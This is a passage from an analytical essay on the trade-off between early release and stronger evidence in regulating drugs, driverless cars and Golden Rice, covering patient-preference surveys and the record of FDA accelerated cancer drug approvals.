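*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives an example in which a trial costs 10 million dollars and each company knows whether its drug works. There are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of approval and the reward for approval is large enough, all the makers of useless drugs apply, and about 56 per cent of approved drugs are useless. A stricter test that cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent makes applying unprofitable for these companies, so only effective drugs are submitted and every approved drug works.

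If a trial costs 10 million dollars, testing a useless drug is profitable at the usual 2.5 per cent threshold only if approval would bring in more than 400 million dollars. At 27.9 per cent, approval need only bring in about 36 million. Many more useless drugs would then be profitable to test, and p falls as they enter trials. The optimal threshold was calculated using the old p, so it may no longer be optimal.

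In the example without an alternative, early release is the better choice unless p falls below one in six, which would take more than five useless candidates for every good one. That could happen for a disease where biology is poorly understood and desperate patients will pay. It is less likely where companies are honestly uncertain, as most are, because a company that thinks its drug has a fair chance would have tested it anyway. The example assumes that companies know for certain whether their drugs work, which makes the effect as large as it can be. In the more general model of *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), the share of false approvals depends on what companies privately know, what they stand to earn and how they feel about risk. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, derive the best threshold for a regulator who anticipates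 all this. They find that errors change in a predictable direction on either side of a critical threshold, a pattern they checked against public data on drug approvals.

The ten-trial analysis concedes the point about marginal therapies and proposes a temporary approval that expires unless new data confirm the benefit. This reduces what a maker can earn from a useless drug, since it gets only a few years of sales, and it keeps the option to withdraw the drug. It works only if unconfirmed approvals actually expire.

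### FDA's draft on Bayesian trials

FDA has moved part of the way towards this approach. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* calls it the agency's clearest endorsement of such methods so far. The draft doesn't bind the agency or companies, and it mostly concerns how to borrow information from outside a trial. FDA's examples include Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* gut infections, which it approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's phase 3 trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. Such borrowing can help a lot with rare diseases, because it gives a small trial some of the strength of a larger one.

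The larger change is in the standard of success. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, describe it as a major break from the past that FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when a trial uses an informative prior, meaning one that carries real outside evidence. If earlier studies already suggest that a drug has an effect, it is odd to judge the design by how it would perform if the drug had none. FDA would also let a company and the agency agree on criteria that weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of not approving an effective one, which is the balance in Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation. But a post on Gelman's blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), criticizes this passage as highly generic and only one paragraph long. FDA has not yet published anything like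 a table of diseases and thresholds.

Companies have an incentive to choose an optimistic prior. If a trial's data turn a prior of 50 per cent into an 80 per cent chance that the drug works, the same data turn a prior of 20 per cent into only 50. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the draft, therefore says companies should fix and justify the prior in the trial protocol. Critics can at least challenge an explicit prior, and Gelman and colleagues want readers to be able to see how much it affects the result. They also argue that the informal alternative is hardly more rigorous. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency didn't consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and in which it approved some drugs on a second review because reviewers reinterpreted the old evidence.

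### Driverless cars that are slightly safer than people

Kalra and Groves of the research institute RAND applied a release-or-wait model to driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer, and varied how fast the cars spread and improve. In the model, early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term, when it often saved over half a million more American lives than waiting.

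Releasing a drug tends to slow its trial, but a car on the road produces data with every mile, and its maker can improve the whole fleet with a software update. For cars, D in the formula could therefore be negative.

But Kalra and Groves took the 10 per cent as given. That amounts to setting p at 1 and h at 0, which makes early release almost certain to come out ahead. In practice, it is hard to know that a car is 10 per cent safer. American drivers kill somebody roughly once every 100 million miles. To demonstrate a death rate 10 per cent below that, with the usual chances of error, a fleet would have to drive about 75 billion miles, which nobody could do before release. A regulator who adopts the 10 per cent rule is therefore releasing cars that might be slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. If those outcomes are equally likely and equally large, the expected gain over the waiting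 period is zero.

Big improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering trips up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. The figure for serious injuries rests on very few events, so its margin of error is wide. The paper can't show whether the cars prevent deaths, because at the national average rate human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. Waymo has since posted figures for well over 100 million miles on its website.

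Waymo seems to have passed, for injuries, the 75 per cent bar that RAND used as an example of asking for too much. This weakens the claim that a demanding standard must lead to a generation of avoidable deaths, but doesn't refute it, because Waymo could hardly have reached that bar without years on public roads. The company first put trained people behind the wheel, then ran driverless cars in small areas, and expanded the service as evidence came in. This staged access falls between the model's two policies and looks better than either.

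The model also left out how the public would react to a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The woman wasn't a customer and hadn't agreed to any risk. A formula in which the patients who might gain are also the ones who might lose leaves out possible harm to people like her, which is called third-party risk. One can add her healthy years to h, but then somebody else's convenience can outweigh her injury.

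### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India's failure to approve the crop had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade. Campaigners for genetically modified crops have quoted the figure since.

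Wesseler and Zilberman made the estimate with an option-value model. They assumed that the Indian government was weighing the health benefits of approval against irrecoverable costs, with more information arriving over time. They then calculated how large those costs would have to look for waiting to make sense, and got about 199 million dollars a year. Because they saw no harm on that scale from the crop itself, they interpreted the figure as a measure of the opposition's political strength.

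This inference requires that a usable crop existed and that the government kept it off the market. Stone and Glover, in *Disembedding Grain* (2017), argued that the crop wasn't ready, and that breeders were still struggling to get the trait into varieties farmers would want to grow. The first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. When Bollinedi and colleagues (2017) bred one of the later versions into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, they got stunted, pale plants with poor yields, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. Approval in 2004 would not have given children a decade of vitamin A. The true T, the time lost waiting for permission rather than for the product, was much shorter than ten years and may have been close to zero.

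The benefit, b, is also uncertain. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated in 2006 that Golden Rice could save India between about 0.2 million and 1.4 million healthy years annually, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used the beta-carotene. India also gives young children high-dose vitamin A capsules, so b is small where the capsules arrive but may be very large where they don't. A child who eats Golden Rice can still have the capsule, whereas the patient in the drug example gives up the old drug to take the new one. The capsules therefore lower the benefit of Golden Rice without adding to the harm, which makes the case for release stronger than in the drug example, provided that the crop grows properly.

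India has not approved golden rice. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it commercially. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit and halted commercial growing until government agencies submitted proof that the crop was safe. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, which treats scientific uncertainty as a reason to prevent possible damage to the environment. In the model's terms, they gave great weight to harm that might be irreversible, but didn't say how many cases of childhood blindness would outweigh it.

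## Ethical arguments and the risks patients say they would accept

A decision model adds up healthy years regardless of whose they are or whether those people agreed to the risk. A dying woman who wants an experimental drug can object that her own life is at stake and that the expected total for 10,000 strangers is irrelevant.

### Choosing one's own risks

Abigail Burroughs, an American student, died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. She had tried to get cetuximab, then an experimental drug, but could not join a trial. FDA approved it for her kind of cancer five years later. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked FDA to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients after phase 1. When FDA refused, the Alliance sued. In 2006 a panel of D.C. Circuit judges found a constitutional right to such drugs for mentally competent, terminally ill adults with no approved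 option left. The full court rejected that right by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

The Alliance's moral argument was that adults may decide what happens to their own bodies, that these patients will soon die without treatment, and that they alone bear the risk. It concluded that the government has no good reason to stop a willing patient, doctor and company. The Alliance offered three analogies to show that American law already accepted something like this.

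The law sometimes excuses people who break a rule to avoid a greater evil, but the judges replied that this defence fails where the legislature has already weighed the evils, as Congress had. The law also makes it a wrong to stop someone from giving another person necessary aid. The judges said that nobody can know a drug is necessary aid until the tests are finished, and they cited an estimate that only 5 per cent of cancer drugs entering trials win approval. Finally, the law lets people use reasonable force against an attacker, but the judges did not think this was comparable to taking an unproven drug with what the Alliance itself called "enormous risks".

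Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, thought that her colleagues had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake, she wrote, even though he can't know whether the car will stop. She was right about the meaning of "necessary", but brakes usually work, whereas an untested cancer drug has something like a one in 20 chance of working and may do harm if it fails. Under the decision model's break-even rule, that chance is worth taking only if the possible benefit is at least 19 times the possible harm. A cure might meet that condition, but two extra months of life probably wouldn't.

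Dying patients still have things to lose. FDA told the Alliance that most experimental cancer drugs can kill patients and badly affect the life they have left. In an earlier case about laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot stones, the Supreme Court held that a drug is unsafe even for the terminally ill if no possible benefit offsets its potential for harm. Many Americans had paid Mexican clinics for laetrile before doctors tested it in 178 patients. The doctors reported in 1982 that it had not substantially helped any of them and that several had nearly lethal levels of cyanide in their blood.

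Passing phase 1 does not rule out such harm. The D.C. Circuit listed drugs that had gone much further in testing before anyone noticed that they increased deaths. Pfizer stopped a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in more than 15,000 patients because more people were dying on it than on placebo. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, raised deaths by 28 per cent.

None of this quite defeats the argument from autonomy, since adults are allowed to make bad choices and even to refuse treatment that would save them. The judges answered that the right to refuse grew out of the law against forcing treatment on people, whereas a right to obtain a drug concerns a product that somebody else has to make and supply. That distinction is good in law but has less moral force when the company is willing to supply the drug. A stronger objection is that a patient can't weigh a risk nobody has measured, though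 she can understand that it is unmeasured and still want the drug.

The argument supports letting an informed adult take the risk, but not approval, which is also a sign to other doctors and patients that the drug has met a standard of evidence. The court left Congress free to strike a different balance, which it did in 2018 with the Right to Try Act.

### Patients who come later

Early access can also hurt later patients by leaving a trial short of recruits. William Schultz, a lawyer who helped plan the workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), said that balancing later patients' interests against those of patients who have no time to wait is one of the most difficult issues any regulator faces.

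Early access conflicts more with research when fewer people have the disease. If 10,000 people have it, a trial of 400 needs only 4 per cent of them, so many others could have the drug without leaving the trial short of participants. If only 500 people have it, the trial needs 80 per cent of them. Early access therefore interferes most with research on rare diseases, whose patients often have the fewest alternatives.

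Opponents can argue that a dying person has no duty to take part in research. If a trial is the only way to get the drug, investigators are using her desperation to recruit her, and chance may still assign her to the placebo. Critics of randomising Ebola patients made a similar complaint. The usual defence is that the placebo group loses nothing known to be valuable while experts are uncertain about the drug. A patient whose only alternative is death may disagree without being irrational.

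Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a way to reduce the conflict. Patients can receive a drug before FDA approves it, so she would open trials to more people and make better use of expanded access before accepting weaker evidence for approval. Patients who join the trials add to what doctors know, and those who can't join may still get the drug through expanded access. The company cannot market the drug until it is approved, so it still has a strong reason to finish the research. She also thinks that leaving everything to patients' choice releases FDA from its duty to make companies prove that their drugs work.

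Wider trials seem the best of the available compromises, but they cost money and don't help patients who live far from any trial hospital. The Alliance had already complained that the existing access programmes were small and that companies had little reason to offer them because they could recover only their costs.

When FDA approves a drug early, Fernandez Lynch and her co-authors want the company to face stricter duties afterwards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ethical Considerations for FDA Accelerated Approval*. Writing about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, Largent, Peterson and Fernandez Lynch (2021) argued that accelerated approval is for promising drugs whose benefit would take much longer to show, not for drugs whose makers have already tested for the benefit and failed to find it. A patient's lack of time is a reason to release a drug before its benefit is known, but not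 after a good trial has found no benefit.

### People who did not choose the risk

The argument from autonomy assumes that the person who takes the risk chose it. Baby KJ's parents chose gene editing for him. Their consent matters because they were trying to protect him, but parents have less freedom to risk a child's life than adults have to risk their own. The panel that sided with the Alliance in 2006 limited the right it recognized to competent adults.

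A patient's consent also doesn't cover the people around him. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, who was dying of heart failure, the heart of a genetically modified pig, under expanded access. He died two months later, and his doctors found a pig virus in him. There is no sign that it infected anyone else, but an unfamiliar animal virus could in principle spread from a recipient to his family and beyond. US guidelines for such transplants therefore call for lifelong monitoring of the patient and advice to close contacts. However desperate Bennett was, doctors needed evidence about that risk because he could not consent to it for other people.

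Delay can harm third parties too. An untreated infectious patient can infect others, and an effective vaccine protects people who never took it. Regulators therefore shouldn't demand zero risk to third parties, because the resulting delay would often expose the same people to a larger risk. They can ask for separate evidence about the risks to third parties and limit early use to a few patients whom doctors can monitor.

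Healthy people who take a vaccine can consent for themselves, but they have much more to lose than dying patients do. If one person in 1,000 would otherwise fall seriously ill, the average recipient gains a thousandth of what a patient with the disease would gain from a cure, while every recipient risks side effects. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about 450 of them, or about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, researchers would have needed about 300,000 recipients without a single case to exclude a risk of that size. Giving a vaccine to healthy people is a reason to demand larger trials, but few trials will be that large, so it is also a reason to widen access in stages and keep counting injuries.

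### "Better than nothing"

People who favour releasing a less-tested product in poor communities often argue that the people there have nothing else. They say that if the product probably helps, withholding it to meet richer people's standard of evidence leaves poor people worse off. This argument is serious, but it is sound only if the product is better than nothing and doesn't displace a better remedy, and if people can refuse it.

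During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, Pfizer tested an antibiotic, trovafloxacin, on children in Kano, Nigeria. Five of the about 100 children given trovafloxacin died, as did six of the about 100 given ceftriaxone, an established drug. Trovafloxacin was probably better than no treatment, since untreated bacterial meningitis kills most people who catch it. But the children had another option, because Doctors Without Borders was giving patients an established antibiotic at the same hospital. Families later said that nobody had told them their children were in an experiment or that they could have had the other treatment. Pfizer denied this and said that the trial had saved lives. It settled with Kano State for $75 million in 2009. If the families' account is right, the argument fails here even though the drug worked.

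Refusing to lower the standard can also be a mistake. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Its maker withdrew it a year later because it caused the bowel to fold into itself in roughly one infant in 10,000. Few American children died of rotavirus, so withdrawal made sense there. Worldwide, the virus was killing more than 400,000 young children a year, about one in every 300 born. Given to a million infants, a vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would have saved about 1,700 lives and caused about 100 bowel injuries. Even if every injury had been fatal, the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Vaccinated children could also still have been given rehydration salts, the standard treatment.

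Governments of poor countries did not want to give their children RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that Americans had judged too dangerous for their own. Their reluctance was understandable, but it probably led to many deaths. Two safer vaccines, each tested by its maker in more than 60,000 infants, followed within a few years, but the World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for all countries until 2009. Although the evidence on RotaShield was the same everywhere, the number of children rotavirus killed differed enough between countries to justify different decisions.

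### Who declares the need

The argument that patients can't wait often comes from the company that wants to sell the product, the doctors who developed it, or a patient group with industry funding. They may be sincere and still gain from exaggerating the need. In the laetrile case, the Supreme Court noted that "resourceful entrepreneurs" had long exploited the market for such treatments, and that Congress could reasonably protect dying patients from them.

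A person's interest in a claim doesn't make it false. AIDS activists stood to gain from faster access, and much of their criticism was right. Officials have interests too, because they get more blame for harmful approvals than for deaths during a delay, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser argued. If the FDA listened only to people with nothing at stake, it would hear from nobody who has the disease. The sensible response is to let people with a stake speak and require them to give reasons that others can check.

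In *Aspiring to Reasonableness in Accelerated Approval*, Largent, Peterson and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that approval decisions rest partly on value judgements about how FDA should use its discretion, as well as on science and law. In accelerated approval, nobody will know for years whether the drug works, so FDA cannot defend its decision by pointing to the result. They propose, roughly, that FDA should instead have reasonable grounds at the time of the decision, which the public can examine. Researchers would still have to follow what later happened to patients and what the drug cost everyone.

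Hospitals that ration care have a more detailed version of the idea, called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* lists its four conditions. Fair-minded people would have to accept the reasons for a decision as relevant, the public must be able to see those reasons, people must be able to challenge the decision, and somebody must enforce the process. For an early release, the lack of any other treatment would be a relevant reason, but the company's need for revenue would not. The FDA would publish why it trusted the surrogate, and patients or outside scientists could contest that before the drug became established.

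The weak point is the phrase "fair-minded". *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* describes an Israeli committee whose members opposed seats for patient organisations, mainly because they thought the organisations' representatives would be biased. A court agreed that patients should have a voice but ruled that they already had one. A rule against bias can easily exclude the people who know most about living with the disease. Publicity also has to be timely. The FDA broadcast its COVID-19 vaccine deliberations live, which let it answer critics far sooner than if it had released transcripts months later.

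Others want to change the FDA itself. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, the bioethicists Mattia Andreoletti and Alessandro Blasimme would add labels that tell patients when a drug has only accelerated approval, and independent review of conflicts of interest. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, draws on interviews with senior FDA officials and a series of earlier approvals to argue for structural reform, in which Congress would set up a separate body to help the FDA decide. That might loosen the agency's ties to companies, though companies would presumably lobby the new body too.

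### What heart-failure patients would accept

All these arguments rely on claims about what patients want, and researchers can test some of those claims. In *Quantifying Benefit-Risk Preferences for Heart Failure Devices*, Reed, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran a discrete-choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways. They recruited people with heart failure from a national web panel and an academic medical centre.

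Each question offered two implantable devices and the option of no device. Patients who chose no device would spend three years with marked limits on physical activity, then two years in the worst of the four standard classes of heart failure. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a later paper on the same survey, explains that a device could add a year with marked limits, a year with milder symptoms, or both. Patients who chose a device would face a 0 to 15 per cent risk of death within 30 days and a risk of up to 40 per cent of complications in hospital.

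Researchers use the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature, then calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the point at which the added risk cancels the benefit. If an extra year is worth 2 points to the average patient, and each percentage point of added death risk subtracts 0.4, the maximum acceptable risk of death for that year is 5 per cent. If the device can also cause bleeding, the patient will accept less than 5 per cent, because the risk of bleeding already offsets part of the benefit. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* describes how to calculate acceptable levels for several risks together.

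The heart-failure patients were willing to trade safety for longer or better lives, but their answers don't support a dramatic loosening of standards. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used these preferences to calculate the best false-positive rate. It was 3.2 per cent, compared with the usual 2.5, and could fall below 2.5 for cautious patients or riskier devices.

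Device makers and FDA paid for that analysis, and several of its authors worked for the companies. MDIC, the consortium that coordinated the work, said that sponsors might use the survey in their own regulatory submissions. These interests are a reason to publish the questions and let others repeat the survey. They don't make the answers wrong, and a result as modest as 3.2 per cent hardly suggests that the sponsors influenced it.

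The severity of their illness and the available alternatives affect patients' answers much as the decision models would predict. Reed, Fairchild and colleagues surveyed patients about a heart-valve procedure in *Patient Preferences for Mitral Valve Procedure-Associated Benefits Reveal Greater Risk Tolerance* and found that they would accept more risk as their symptoms worsened. In *Patient Risk-Benefit Preferences for Transcatheter Versus Surgical Mitral Valve Repair*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked patients to choose between surgery and a less invasive alternative. Other things being equal, patients on average preferred surgery only if it took them from marked limitation to none and the improvement lasted five years.

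Patients also care about more than survival. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* reports the answers of 307 people in China, Taiwan and South Korea with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They would accept one more percentage point of risk of severe disability if their risk of death over three years fell by 0.36 points, so they treated severe disability as a little over a third as bad as death. Someone who assumes that very ill people have nothing to lose could easily overlook that harm.

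### Would cancer patients rather wait?

The heart and stroke surveys concern known risks, but early release mostly involves uncertainty about whether a product works at all. FDA has justified its flexibility by saying that patients will accept less certainty in return for earlier access. Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit*, tested this claim with 870 American adults who had some experience of cancer. Participants imagined having incurable cancer and chose between two new drugs that might extend their lives by one to five months. The drugs differed in how long FDA would take to approve them, from no wait to two years, and in how strongly the evidence linked slower tumour growth to longer life.

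On average, participants would wait up to 21.7 months to move from very low to high certainty that the drug would lengthen their lives. Collecting survival data for a cancer drug takes about 11 to 19 months, so many said they would wait longer than that. How well the drug slowed tumour growth made no significant difference to their choices. People aged 55 or over, people on lower incomes, non-white participants and those whose imagined life expectancy was shortest minded waiting the most.

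This is good evidence against the idea that cancer patients want every drug as soon as possible, but weaker evidence about people who are dying. Only 21 per cent of the participants had ever had cancer; the others had a relative or close friend with it. Forrest and colleagues also removed questions in which the wait was longer than the patient had to live, which they considered nonsensical. That was reasonable, but it excluded the situation the Abigail Alliance was complaining about. Somebody with six months left could not have said in this survey whether she would wait two years. The drugs also offered at most five extra months, so participants had little to gain by hurrying. They might have answered differently about a possible cure.

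### What the answers can justify

Surveys can supply the weights for a decision model. It's better to ask patients how they compare an early death with a lost year than to let officials guess. The answers can also show where those who claim to speak for patients, including FDA, are wrong.

Surveys of the risks patients would accept can't show that a product works. Even if every patient with a disease would accept a 10 per cent risk of death for an extra year of life, regulators would still need evidence that the product provides that year. Patients' answers also can't settle what risks other people should run. And surveys miss some of the people whose answers matter most, because the sickest patients are often too ill to take part.

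Averages can also hide a conflict between patients. If most would wait for better evidence and some would not, early release helps the impatient but can be unfair to the cautious, even though they can decline the drug. The cautious want to know whether it works, and they will never find out if so many others take it that the trial can't recruit.

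## How products approved early have turned out

FDA has granted accelerated approvals since 1992, long enough for researchers to study how the drugs turned out. More than 80 per cent of these approvals are for cancer, so most of the evidence is about cancer drugs. FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as lung cancer that has spread, so one drug can have several approvals. When FDA decides that a company has verified the drug's benefit for a use, it converts the accelerated approval for that use into an ordinary one.

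*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) draws on public records to identify 129 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. More than five years after approval, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 (43 per cent) of the 46 uses approved by the end of 2017 helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life. Another 19 had not shown either benefit, and seven still had no results.

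FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 uses, or 63 per cent, to ordinary approval. Another ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years. According to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, 14 of the 29 converted uses had lengthened life, six had improved only its quality, and nine had done neither. Those nine and the ten withdrawn uses make up the 19 failures, so about half the uses that failed this test gained ordinary approval anyway.

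Some of the drugs in that 57 per cent may still be useful. The figure includes seven uses that had no results, and without them the success rate is 20 out of 39, or 51 per cent. The comparison group in a cancer trial also usually gets the standard treatment, and *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the "failures" were drugs not shown to be better than that treatment. The difference between such a drug and a useless one matters a great deal to patients who have already tried the standard treatment, but little to those who could have had it instead.

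In the decision model's example, early release breaks even at a success rate of 17 per cent for patients with no other treatment and 83 per cent for those who must give up a decent one. A success rate of 43 to 51 per cent falls between the two, so it supports early release for people with no alternative much better than for everyone with the disease.

### Why FDA converts drugs that have not lengthened life

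Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among the 129 uses. FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies) or similar measures, and 7 on response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink). It converted the remaining use, pembrolizumab for advanced bladder cancer, despite a negative confirmatory trial. A drug can therefore receive early approval based on one surrogate and permanent approval based on another.

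There are practical reasons for this. In a trial that compares two groups of equal size, the number of events investigators need to record is roughly

events = 31.4 ÷ [ln(m₂ ÷ m₁)]²

where m₁ and m₂ are the median times in the two groups, the events happen at a steady rate, and the conventions about false alarms and missed effects are the usual ones. Suppose a drug delays progression from six months to ten, and adds the same four months to a median survival of 30. The trial needs about 120 patients to progress to detect the delay, but about 2,000 to die to detect the longer survival. Many trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. Switching is fair to them, but it makes survival in the two groups more alike, so a drug that lengthens life may seem not to.

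In some diseases the surrogate is good enough that a survival trial would be pointless. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* makes this objection using imatinib, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval in 2001 and converted it to full approval two years later based on progression-free survival. No randomised trial designed to detect longer survival has tested it. Two of the seven conversions based on response were for later drugs against the same leukaemia.

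The objection is right about leukaemia, but many other cancers have no surrogate that good. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports Cliff's own view that trials in highly lethal cancers should emphasise survival and trials in slower ones should collect good data on quality of life. This is sensible partly because deaths accumulate quickly in a lethal cancer, so although its severity is a reason to release a drug sooner, survival, which is the best evidence, also takes less time to measure.

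Companies often run the confirmatory trial in different patients from those the drug was first approved to treat. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the approved use changed, most often to an earlier stage of treatment. More patients may benefit if such a trial succeeds, but it doesn't directly show whether the drug helps the very ill people it was first approved to treat. If the trial fails, their doctors can't tell whether the drug is useless for everyone or only for healthier patients. FDA also has less leverage after conversion, because it can no longer threaten to end a conditional approval.

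### Delays, and whether decisions are getting faster

Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) compiled the wider record in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, written for ICER, an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals across all diseases between 1992 and 2021, and had converted half of them to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Many of the others were too recent to have been resolved. But in 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the trials' original completion dates.

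An analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that the average time to convert a cancer use fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found that it rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. According to AACR, that rise occurred within 2013–2017, so it concerns a few dozen approvals over five years, whereas the other analysis compares two decades with the period that followed. Both findings can be right if conversions around 2013 were unusually quick.

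The 2.3-year figure may also be too low. Suppose the FDA grants ten drugs accelerated approval early in 2022, and five convert after 18 months and five after five years. The average for conversions completed by the end of 2024 would be 1.5 years, although the true average is 3.25. The analysis has this problem if it groups drugs by the year of their accelerated approval. Liu and colleagues largely avoided it by waiting at least five years.

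Both analyses found that withdrawal has become faster. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2 in one and from 9.9 to 3.6 in the other. The number of withdrawals has also risen, from six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then. Slower conversion can be worthwhile if the company is waiting for survival data, but there is little benefit in taking longer to withdraw a drug that failed.

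### The estimate of 263,000 life-years

A count of approvals gives a drug for 300 people the same weight as one for 30,000. Ágnes Benedict and colleagues at Evidera, a research consultancy, instead estimated how much longer patients lived. In *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, they estimated that early approval gave about 911,000 American cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life between 2006 and 2022. Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the research. Liu and colleagues also had an interested funder, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for lower drug prices.

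For 69 treatments with survival data, Benedict's team estimated how many people used each one between its accelerated and full approval. They derived survival curves with and without the new drug from the median survival in trials, then added up the difference over all those patients. They included drugs that companies later withdrew. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000.

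In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) made a separate estimate for Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. They object that the industry-funded study excluded 47 per cent of eligible uses, relied partly on non-randomised trials, and gave no details of the database it used for patient numbers. The exclusions would inflate that study's total only if some of the missing drugs shortened lives, but they do leave out patients who took a drug and gained nothing.

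Naci and colleagues studied 90 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They used one large insurer's claims to estimate the share of each drug's patients who took it for the approved use, then applied those shares to all of Medicare. They also assumed that patients die at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a drug that raises median survival from 12 months to 18 raises average survival from about 17 months to 26, so 1,000 patients gain a total of about 720 years of life if they are all followed until death. The researchers counted any survival gain recorded in a drug's trial, even one that could be due to chance, and counted no gain where there were no survival data.

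| | Industry-funded estimate | Medicare estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | About 911,000 in the US | 178,708 in Medicare |
| Period | 2006–2022 | Treated 2012–2020, followed to the end of 2022 |
| Uses without survival data | Left out | Counted as no gain |
| Life-years gained | 263,000 | 76,164 |
| Average gain per patient | 3.5 months | 5.1 months |

The critics estimated a higher average gain (last row). The totals differ widely mostly because the teams counted different numbers of patients, so the Medicare study doesn't refute the claim that early approval has added a great many years of life.

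Hardly any patients gained close to the average of five months, because the added years of life were concentrated in a few uses. Three uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of those years. Of the 90 uses, 41 did not lengthen life and four appeared to shorten it. About 48 per cent of the patients took a drug for a use with no survival benefit, and another 6.5 per cent took one whose effect on survival is unknown.

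Three of the six breast cancer uses lengthened life. FDA converted those three to full approval after an average of 16 months, while the uses without a survival benefit stayed in early access for an average of 36. If equal numbers of patients had started each drug every month during early access, only about 31 per cent of them would have received one that lengthened life. The decision model assumed that good and bad drugs wait equally long for a trial result. If bad ones wait longer, early release is worth less than the model implies, and a deadline for the confirmatory trial is worth more.

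Estimates for breast cancer can also depend heavily on which drugs and patients they include. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract, estimates that 233,305 patients with earlier access to ten breast cancer drugs gained nearly 160,000 years of life, or about eight months each. Naci and colleagues estimate that 31,245 Medicare patients gained 1,648 years, or about 19 days each.

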